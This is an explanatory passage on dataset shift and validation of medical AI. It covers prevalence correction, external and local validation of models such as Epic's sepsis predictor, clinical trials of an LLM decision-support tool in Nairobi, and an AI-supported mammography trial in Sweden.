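A hospital that buys a diagnostic system will use it on patients the developers never saw. These patients may be older or less ill, and their scans may come from a different machine. Researchers use the term dataset shift for any such difference between the data used to build a system and the data it later receives. Some shifts are harmless, and simple arithmetic can correct others, but a few make a system nearly useless. A clinician who cannot check individual recommendations is unlikely to notice the problem. The main way to detect it is external validation, which means testing the finished system on patients from a place, time or group whose data were not used to build it.

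### What can change between one hospital and another

| What differs | Discrimination | Calibration | Usual correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the disease is | Stays the same | Risks too high or too low overall | Adjust the odds for the new prevalence |
| Which kinds of patient come | Changes, and falls if the patients are more alike | Stays the same if the risks were right for each kind | Often none |
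| Equipment or record-keeping | Often falls | Often fails | Recalibrate if the ranking is still good; otherwise standardise the measurements or retrain |
| How findings relate to disease | Often falls | Fails | Retrain on new patients |

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) explains the first two rows by what each measure depends on. Discrimination depends on how the findings of ill patients differ from those of healthy ones, while calibration depends on what proportion of patients with a given set of findings are ill.

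In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the findings, as a stroke causes changes on a brain scan. If strokes are more common among a specialist centre's patients but look the same as elsewhere, the model's sensitivity, specificity and AUROC do not change, but its predicted probabilities become too low. In prognosis, the findings usually come before the outcome. A diabetes clinic has more patients at high risk of a heart attack than a general practice does. But if a 60-year-old with diabetes has the same risk in both places, a model that estimated risk accurately for such patients in general practice will also do so at the clinic. Its AUROC may still fall, because patients who all have diabetes are harder to rank by risk.

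A lower AUROC at a new site therefore does not always mean the model is bad. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new patients. About a third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more like one another than the original patients were.

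Van Amsterdam checked the theory against 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. As predicted, AUROC varied more between studies for prognostic models, with about eight times the variance seen for diagnostic ones. But only 11 of the models were diagnostic, and the data included no usable figures on calibration. The theory also implies that if a diagnostic model's AUROC and calibration both hold up at a new hospital, the hospital may have been too similar to the first to test the model. A steady AUROC with shifted calibration is better evidence that the model is robust to a change of setting.

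### When only the prevalence changes

As the first section showed, a flag is less often right where the disease is rarer. Suppose a system's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. In the clinic where its developers tested it, 20% of patients had the disease, and a flag was right 69% of the time. In a general practice where 2% have the disease, a flag is right only 15.5% of the time.

The quickest way to calculate these figures is with odds. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the rate at which the system flags ill patients divided by the rate at which it flags healthy ones:

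Likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

Odds of disease after a flag = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Even if a flag multiplies the odds of having a condition by nine in two populations, a flagged patient's probability of having it depends on how common it is in each. At a prevalence of 20%, the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.25, which is a probability of 69%. At a prevalence of 2%, they rise from 0.0204 to 0.184, which is a probability of 15.5%.

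A system that states probabilities needs the same correction. The developer multiplies the odds of each stated risk by the ratio of the new odds of disease to the old, here 0.0204/0.25, or 0.082. A stated risk of 69% becomes 15.5%, and one of 90% becomes 42%. This is the intercept correction from the section on calibration, but calculated from the two prevalences instead of local outcomes. A clinic that knows roughly how common the disease is among its patients can therefore make the correction without a validation study.

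The correction is valid only if patients with the disease have the same range of findings in both places, and so do patients without it. Often they don't. People tend to see a general practitioner earlier, when a disease is milder and harder to detect. People in a hospital clinic who turn out not to have the disease often have another one that resembles it, so false alarms may be more common there. If the system's sensitivity in general practice were 70% and its specificity 95%, the likelihood ratio would be 14. A flag would be right 22% of the time, which is better than the correction predicts, but the system would miss three in ten patients with the disease instead of one in ten.

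Such differences, which researchers call spectrum effects, are common. Van Calster and colleagues, for example, describe how several ovarian cancer models performed at 17 centres in seven countries. In specialist cancer centres, 26% of the women had a malignant tumour and the models' AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95. In the other hospitals, 10% had a malignant tumour and the AUROCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.93.

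Sensitivity and specificity can change between patient populations. IDx-DR is a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, it had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity in a large prospective trial, but 95.9% and 68.5% in a later comparison with a rival program. Those figures imply that the likelihood ratio of an alarm fell from 9.4 to 3.0. A clinic that used the trial's figures and adjusted only for prevalence would have trusted each alarm far too much.

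### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a medical record software company, built a model that scores every inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan.

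Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but at Michigan it was 0.63. The model raised an alert for 18% of patients and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who developed sepsis (67%). Of the patients it flagged, 12% developed sepsis. The likelihood ratio was 1.9, so an alert slightly less than doubled the odds of sepsis. Only 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis that the model flagged had not received timely antibiotics.

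Part of the gap came from differences in how Epic and the University of Michigan researchers defined success. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The model's inputs also included antibiotics, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and discounted alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that it answered a question of little use to a hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations.

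Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Epic based it on Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition, and each hospital trains it on its own records (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. To compare the systems, they set the model's threshold in each one so that it detected 60% of sepsis cases.

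| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one in all four health systems, but the results differed greatly between them, even though each had tuned the model to its own patients. With Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have detected fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. An alert multiplied the odds that a patient had sepsis by about 15 at MetroHealth and about five in Oregon, but Oregon's alerts were right more often because sepsis was over three times as common there.

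The table also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using the scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of Michigan's cases and 10% of Emory's. If those cases count as missed, the model's sensitivity was 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. A hospital with a slow laboratory would get even worse results from the same software.

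### Chest X-rays that revealed the hospital

An image classifier can fail at a new hospital because it relies on features specific to the hospital where it was trained. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Someone who ranked the combined images by hospital alone would have achieved an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

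The networks could easily have used this shortcut. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, it was right for more than 99.9% of images from these two hospitals. The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from them, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. People labelled the Indiana images by hand, while software labelled the rest, which may explain some of the drop.

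The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5% of the patients in each set had pneumonia. They varied only how those cases were split between the two hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the original two hospitals. When it was about ten times as common at one of them, the network's score rose at the original hospitals but not in Indiana.

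Van Calster and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a network for detecting hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.78 on ordinary test images. The AUROC dropped to 0.67 when researchers compared patients of the same age, sex and build with similar pain and falls, and to 0.52, hardly better than chance, when they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the request.

Developers can guard against this by calculating the AUROC within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, and by keeping at least one hospital out of training. Some newer image models have passed such tests. In *Deep Learning on Histopathological Images to Predict Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk*, Shamai, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tuned a model on tumour slides from a large US trial to predict which patients would have a high score on Oncotype DX, a genetic test that costs about $4,000. Its AUROC was 0.898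 on other patients from the trial and between 0.858 and 0.903 at four hospitals in Israel and Chicago. The model started from a network already trained on 171,189 slides, which probably helped it handle differences in staining and scanning.

### Google's retinal screening in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and some 200 retina specialists. In its screening programme, nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures away, and a reply can take ten weeks. A Google system could answer in minutes. In a test on 25,326 stored photographs from the national programme, it missed fewer cases than human graders but raised slightly more false alarms. However, the test included only photographs that someone had judged good enough to grade.

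Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics and found that local conditions affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. Rooms were often too bright for good retinal photographs, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images without grading them. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist, even if their eyes were healthy. If a system has a specificity of 95% on the images it grades but rejects 20% of all images, it sends 24% of healthy patients to a specialist.

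Google and its Thai partners then ran a prospective study at nine primary care sites, with retina specialists rereading every image as a safeguard. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients, compared with 84.8% for the specialists. Both had a specificity of about 95%. The study excluded people whose eyes nobody could photograph but counted ungradable images as a reason for referral, and 31.5% of patients were referred overall. In India, where the system has screened more than 600,000 people, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537. The system's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%, and it graded the severe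 cases it missed as moderate.

### Designing a validation study

In the simplest external test, called a temporal test, researchers build the system on patients from before a certain date and test it on later patients at the same hospital. This is easy to do and shows whether the system is already going out of date, but the scanners, laboratory and record-keeping habits are mostly the same. A geographic test uses patients from other hospitals. Researchers with data from several hospitals can leave out each one in turn, build the system on the rest and test it on the one they left out. A hospital deciding whether to switch a system on needs local validation, a test on its own recent patients, because only that test includes its own equipment and records.

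These validation methods can all use stored records, but stored records are tidier than live ones. For example, a blood result timed at 9:00 may not have reached the computer until 10:30. In a silent trial, the system runs on current patients, and the software saves each recommendation without showing it to anyone. Researchers later compare the recommendations with the diagnoses. The trial reveals missing data, delays and rejected images. It also prevents incorporation bias, because the hidden recommendations can't influence the diagnoses they are compared with. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 imaging studies, most of which relied on internal tests or public datasets, and recommends silent trials before deployment.

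The second Epic study shows why it matters to hide a system's alerts from clinicians during validation. Clinicians could see the new version's alerts, while the old version ran silently for comparison. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a clinician has ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert from the new version could therefore prompt the orders that made it count as correct, an advantage the old version lacked. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the new version's accuracy, though sepsis rates did not change after the switch. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

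The number of patients depends on how precise the answer has to be. Richard Riley and colleagues have worked out sample sizes for each of the main measures, in place of the usual rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. One of these measures is the ratio of observed to expected cases (O/E), which is 1 if the stated risks are right on average. If φ is the prevalence and SE is the standard error the researchers will accept for the logarithm of the ratio, the number of patients is

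n = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

If the standard error (SE) of ln(O/E), the log of the ratio of observed to expected cases, is 0.1, the 95% confidence interval for O/E runs from about 18% below the estimate to 22% above it. Reaching that precision takes 900 patients if 10% have the disease and 4,900 if 2% do. Halving the SE takes four times as many patients. The calibration slope usually needs more patients than O/E does, and a study has to be large enough for whichever of its reported measures needs the most.

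A validation study needs to report accuracy as well as calibration for each subgroup. Fahad and colleagues cite a program for outlining skin lesions that scored 0.904 out of 1 for agreement with experts' outlines on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin. Each subgroup result also needs a confidence interval. If a system finds 180 of 200 cancers overall, the interval for its sensitivity runs from 85% to 93%. If 20 of those 200 patients belong to a minority and the system finds 18 of their cancers, its sensitivity is again 90%, but the interval runs from 70% to 97%, so the system could be much worse for them. Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bedside to bench* that building a separate model for each group also makes predictions less certain, because each model is built from a smaller sample.

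### How much results vary between sites

When researchers combine several sites, they usually report an average with a confidence interval. A hospital that was not in the study needs a prediction interval, the range in which the result at a new site will probably fall:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true results between sites, SE is the standard error of the average, and *t* is a multiplier that is larger when there are few sites. Adding sites shrinks SE but not τ, so the prediction interval stays wide if the true results differ widely between sites.

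The four AUROCs for Epic's second version, for example, each have a confidence interval of only about 0.01 either way, so nearly all of the variation between them is real. Their average, calculated on the logit scale to keep the result below 1, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.79 to 0.93, but the prediction interval for a fifth health system is about 0.62 to 0.97. Even with 227,091 hospital visits, four sites are too few to predict the AUROC at another site with much precision.

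Testing at more sites makes the prediction interval more informative, but the interval can still show that performance varies widely. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) averaged 0.65, with a prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89. A new hospital might therefore have had anywhere from about a quarter to nearly twice the number of deaths the model predicted.

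Such calculations require each study to report enough detail. *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* reviewed six studies from low- and middle-income countries, including Zambia and Rwanda. All reported high accuracy, but the reviewers could not combine their results because some studies lacked confidence intervals or the underlying counts.

### What a clinic can estimate without local diagnoses

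Many clinics have no pathologist and no way to follow up patients, so they cannot establish who was ill, but they can still count how many patients the system flags. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same as before, they can calculate the local prevalence using the formula for true prevalence in the section on reference standards. Suppose the system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 11.6% of a clinic's patients. The prevalence is then (0.116 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 2%, from which the clinic can calculate that 15.5% of flagged patients are ill.

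But suppose an older camera has lowered the specificity to 85%. The system now flags 16.5% of patients, and the formula gives a prevalence of 8% when the true prevalence is 2%. The clinic would conclude that a flag is right 44% of the time, when the true figure is 11%. The unlabelled data can't show whether the extra flags come from more disease or more false alarms.

If the clinic's patients differ in some known way, such as age, researchers can reweight the original test results. For example, if people over 75 were 10% of the original patients and are 30% of the new ones, each older patient in the original data counts three times and each younger one about 0.78 times. This assumes that an 80-year-old with given findings has the same chance of disease in both places, and that the original data included enough 80-year-olds. Reweighting cannot show how the system performs on kinds of patients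 missing from the original data.

Shamai and colleagues adjusted their breast cancer model to each new hospital without using any genetic test results from it. They estimated the average genetic score of 100 local patients from clinical features such as tumour grade, then rescaled the model's output to match. Some of the hospitals did have genetic results, so the researchers could confirm afterwards that the adjustment made the model's performance more consistent. A hospital without genetic results has to assume that clinical features predict the average score as well for its patients as they did elsewhere. Like other simple recalibration, the rescaling cannot restore an AUROC that has fallen.

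The system's own confidence is the least safe estimate to rely on, as Eniolade's test of kidney disease models in Boston showed. A small set of cases with firm diagnoses is more useful than any of these estimates. With even 50 such cases, the clinic with the old camera would see that its flags were right far less than 44% of the time.

### LLMs and African patients

An LLM has no fixed set of inputs and often no known training population, but its recommendations can still be wrong for a new place. Its estimates of how common each disease is come from its training text, much of which describes richer countries. A child with a fever is far more likely to have malaria in western Kenya than in Boston. The model may also recommend an MRI scan where there is no scanner. Mentioning the location in the question is an informal version of the prevalence correction, but nobody knows how accurately the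 model will adjust.

Tobi Olatunji and colleagues tested 30 LLMs on *AfriMed-QA* (2024), a set of about 15,000 questions in English from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries. The models scored clearly lower on its multiple-choice questions than on questions from the US medical licensing examination, and results varied between countries and specialties. Models specialised for medicine did worse than general ones. Small models that can run without an internet connection, which are most useful to remote clinics, struggled to reach a pass mark.

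Geography may not fully explain the gap between the models' scores on the African and US questions. The US set has been online for years, so the models may have learned some of the answers, and the African questions may be harder. Researchers could separate these explanations by writing each case twice, once for each setting, much as the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench did.

Examination questions are also tidier than the ones health workers ask. Samuel Rutunda and colleagues (2025) collected questions from community health workers in Rwanda, and experts rated answers to 524 of them from five LLMs and from local clinicians. All five LLMs scored higher than the clinicians. The LLMs did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda, the national language, but still scored higher than the clinicians. Local clinicians were the right comparison because health workers would otherwise ask them. But the experts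 rated written answers, which suits LLMs, and nobody followed up patients to see whether the advice was right. All of these models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher on both tests.

### Whether a system is ever validated

Van Calster and colleagues argue that researchers should stop calling models "validated". Patients, measurements and medical practice differ between places and change over time, so a good result describes a model's performance in one place at one time. They also question journals that require every new model to be externally validated, since developers can pick the one hospital where it did well. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* similarly warns that readers may wrongly take "validated" to mean approved for clinical use, even though many models that have been through some form of validation still perform poorly.

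Alexey Youssef and colleagues go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), arguing that results from one hospital cannot show that a system is safe at another, so each hospital should test it before use and keep testing it afterwards. The Epic results support this view, since neither the developer's figures nor those from three other health systems would have predicted the system's performance at Michigan.

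Local validation is difficult for small hospitals because they have few patients and few statisticians. A hospital with 3,000 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 2.2% has 66 cases a year, so it would need about three years to collect 200. By then, the software or the patients might have changed. In a national survey that Paige Nong and colleagues published in 2025, 61% of US hospitals that used predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals with healthy finances were more likely to have done these checks.

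However, a small hospital can find out that a model performs far worse than expected with fewer than 200 cases. Suppose it expects a model to detect 60% of sepsis cases, and the model detects 22 out of 66, the same share as the first Epic model detected at Michigan. The 95% confidence interval runs from 23% to 45%, which rules out 60%. But 66 cases are too few for a reliable calibration curve or a result for each ethnic group. For those, small hospitals have to rely on larger studies with many sites, or combine their results. The four health systems in the second Epic study each ran the same analysis on their own records and pooled only the results, so no patient data left any of them. A group of small hospitals with the same software could do the same if someone wrote the analysis for them.

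## Whether patients do better: randomised trials

For many recommendations, nobody learns the correct answer. If a child with a fever gets an antibiotic and recovers, nobody can tell whether that child would have recovered without it. A randomised trial avoids this problem because researchers don't have to judge individual recommendations. They randomly assign patients to care with or without the system's help, then count how many in each group do badly. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar in age, illness and everything else, including things nobody recorded, so a clear difference in outcomes must come from the system.

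A trial also measures what clinicians do with the advice, since a correct recommendation doesn't help the patient if the clinician ignores it. The experiments with planted errors described earlier were randomised too, but they used fictitious patients, so they could measure only the clinicians' answers.

A trial's main limitation is that its result is an average, so a system that saved ten patients and harmed ten others would appear to have no effect.

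### AI Consult in Nairobi

AI Consult is an LLM-based tool used by Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. As the officer fills in each part of the patient's record, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o and then shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer can open, or a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

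Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives an example from clinical officer Vyonne Njeri, who thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold until a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his heart and heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each clinic to use AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know the tool existed, rated the records of 5,666 visits. After a month's induction, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply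 that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from 56.6% to 49.4%.

The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappa was 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment). They did not know which clinicians had the tool, so their disagreement is more likely to have hidden part of a real difference between the groups than to have created a false one.

A more serious concern is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study those using it wrote notes about a fifth longer than their colleagues'. A clinician who gave the same care but described it better would seem to have made fewer errors. The reduction in treatment errors was larger, between 19% and 22%, when LLMs did the rating. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because an LLM's feedback had already shaped the notes. OpenAI, which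 makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

In a follow-up call eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call.

### Why researchers randomise clinicians

If Penda had randomised patients, so that Njeri had the tool for some and not for others, patients in the comparison group would also have benefited from what she learned from it, and the tool would have seemed less useful than it was. After the case of the boy with the heart defect, for example, she would probably listen more carefully to the next feverish baby whether or not the tool was on. The 2025 study found signs of such learning. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%. Among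 the others, for whom the software ran silently, it stayed between 45% and 50%.

Researchers therefore often randomise clinicians or whole clinics, a design called cluster randomisation. ReachMD describes a review of 74 randomised trials of digital safety tools in primary care, most of which used cluster randomisation. This design is less likely to produce similar groups than randomising individual patients, because there are fewer units to randomise, and it needs more patients.

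### The trial and its two results

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 to a record system with AI Consult and 51 to the same system without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians from a panel of six judged each reported event. Neither the research assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

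Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. These counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly worse with AI. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours AI but is not statistically significant. In news coverage of the trial, University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the unadjusted rates, while Michigan Public reports the adjusted result, as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not significant.

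The two results can go in opposite directions if the groups are spread unevenly across clinics. Suppose a tool prevents a quarter of the failures at each of two clinics.

| | With AI: patients | With AI: failures | Without AI: patients | Without AI: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 2,800 | 84 (3%) | 1,200 | 48 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 1,200 | 9 (0.75%) | 2,800 | 28 (1%) |
| Both | 4,000 | 93 (2.3%) | 4,000 | 76 (1.9%) |

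The AI group has more failures overall only because most of its patients went to clinic A, where patients do worse with or without the tool. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion.

The Kenyan trial had this kind of imbalance. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. Penda's clinics serve different populations, so their failure rates probably differ somewhat.

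The adjusted result is therefore the better one, but it depends heavily on a statistical model. The model separates the effects of the tool, 16 clinics and 103 clinicians using only 196 failures, fewer than two per clinician. Balancing the groups within each clinic, as Penda did in the 2025 study, would have left less for the model to correct. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but these estimates are not independent because the method pulls each one towards the average.

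The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial did not show that AI Consult helps patients, but it did not rule out a worthwhile benefit. The evidence on serious harm is even weaker. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were admitted to hospital, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe but caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

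The comparison group may also have been better than clinicians who had never seen such a tool. Penda had offered an earlier version of AI Consult since February 2024, and the 2025 study ended four days before the trial began, so many clinicians in the comparison group had probably already learned from the tool.

### What clinicians did with severe alerts

The six physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, neutral in 4.0%, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The six physicians judged 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

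The panel rated the advice as safe in all but 82 of the 1,000 alerts, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned advice it had rated as safe. Human oversight, which is meant to stop bad advice from reaching patients, mostly stopped good advice here. The rate at which clinicians override right advice (*r* in the formula from the section on detecting wrong recommendations) was therefore high.

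The review provides much less evidence on whether clinicians catch dangerous advice, because only 42 recommendations were unsafe or inappropriate. If clinicians had rejected 30 of them, for example, the 95% confidence interval for their rejection rate would run from 56% to 83%. The review also covered only red alerts, so it left out the serious mistakes that the software marked green.

Some of the decisions may have been better than they looked, because a clinician might know but not record that a patient had refused a test or could not afford it. Advice can also be safe and appropriate without being useful. Njeri told Michigan Public that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, and that the others are seldom wrong.

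Clinicians can learn to act on more alerts. At the start of the 2025 study, clinicians with AI Consult left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as those who could not see the alerts. Penda then coached them and showed each one how they compared with their colleagues, and the share fell to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% during the induction month and 13% afterwards. The researchers added no such incentives in the later trial.

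Encouraging clinicians to follow alerts makes sense when more than nine in ten are sound, but it will probably also make them accept more of the bad ones, and it could do harm if the system is less reliable. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, who wrote a care plan for each patient and then revised it after feedback from an LLM. A physician examined the same patient separately and wrote another plan. Of the changes the LLM recommended, 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second, so they hardly filtered the advice.

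### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%. They accept a 5% risk of a false positive result and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the fall is real. The number of patients in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. With these rates, *n* is about 10,800.

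That would be enough if researchers randomised patients one by one. In a cluster trial, patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information. The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures this similarity as the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians. Researchers multiply the number of patients by the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

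where *m* is the number of patients per clinician. The Kenyan trial analysed about 91 per clinician. If the ICC is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, so each group needs about 20,500 patients.

Running the trial for longer with the same clinicians would not have been enough. With an ICC of 0.01, one clinician's patients provide at most as much information as 100 independent patients (1/ICC), however many patients the clinician sees. The 51 clinicians in the comparison group could therefore have provided at most the equivalent of 5,100 independent patients, less than half the 10,800 required. The trial would have needed at least 108 clinicians in each group, but Penda has only slightly more than 100 in total.

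Agweyu and colleagues planned for 9,000 patients, which they calculated was enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. This was optimistic, because even if treatment errors caused every failure and failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the 2025 study, the rate would drop only from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Detecting that drop would take about 46,000 patients in each group, before allowing for clustering. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

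One reason is that many primary care patients get better whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's announcement that even a meaningful improvement in clinical reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly.

### Mammography and interval cancers

A trial is easier to interpret when its outcome depends closely on the system's task. In breast screening, the task is to find cancers on mammograms, and cancers that screening misses often become apparent later. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

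The Swedish MASAI trial used this outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Because the software works on each mammogram separately, the trial could randomise individual women (105,934 in total). In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

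There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was just below 1.20, so the result met the 20% non-inferiority margin the researchers had set. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

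The trial therefore shows that AI can replace much of the second reading without a large increase in missed cancers. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), so the trial does not show that AI reduces missed cancers, despite the university's headline of "fewer missed cancer cases".

Sensitivity improved significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if interval cancers don't fall. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years, the AI group should have had roughly 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Even the favourable end of the confidence interval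 corresponds to about 33 fewer.

Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have appeared later or never. Finding a slow cancer early may save a woman's life, but treating one that would never have caused her problems only does harm. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell these cases apart, so interval cancers are still a substitute for the outcome that matters most, deaths from breast cancer.

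### Whether better care on paper is better care

Researchers often measure process, meaning what clinicians did, because measuring outcomes requires such large trials. By the formula above, a trial would need only about 750 patients per group, before allowing for clustering, to detect the 2025 study's fall in treatment errors from 56.6% to 49.4%. Patients may or may not benefit when a process measure improves.

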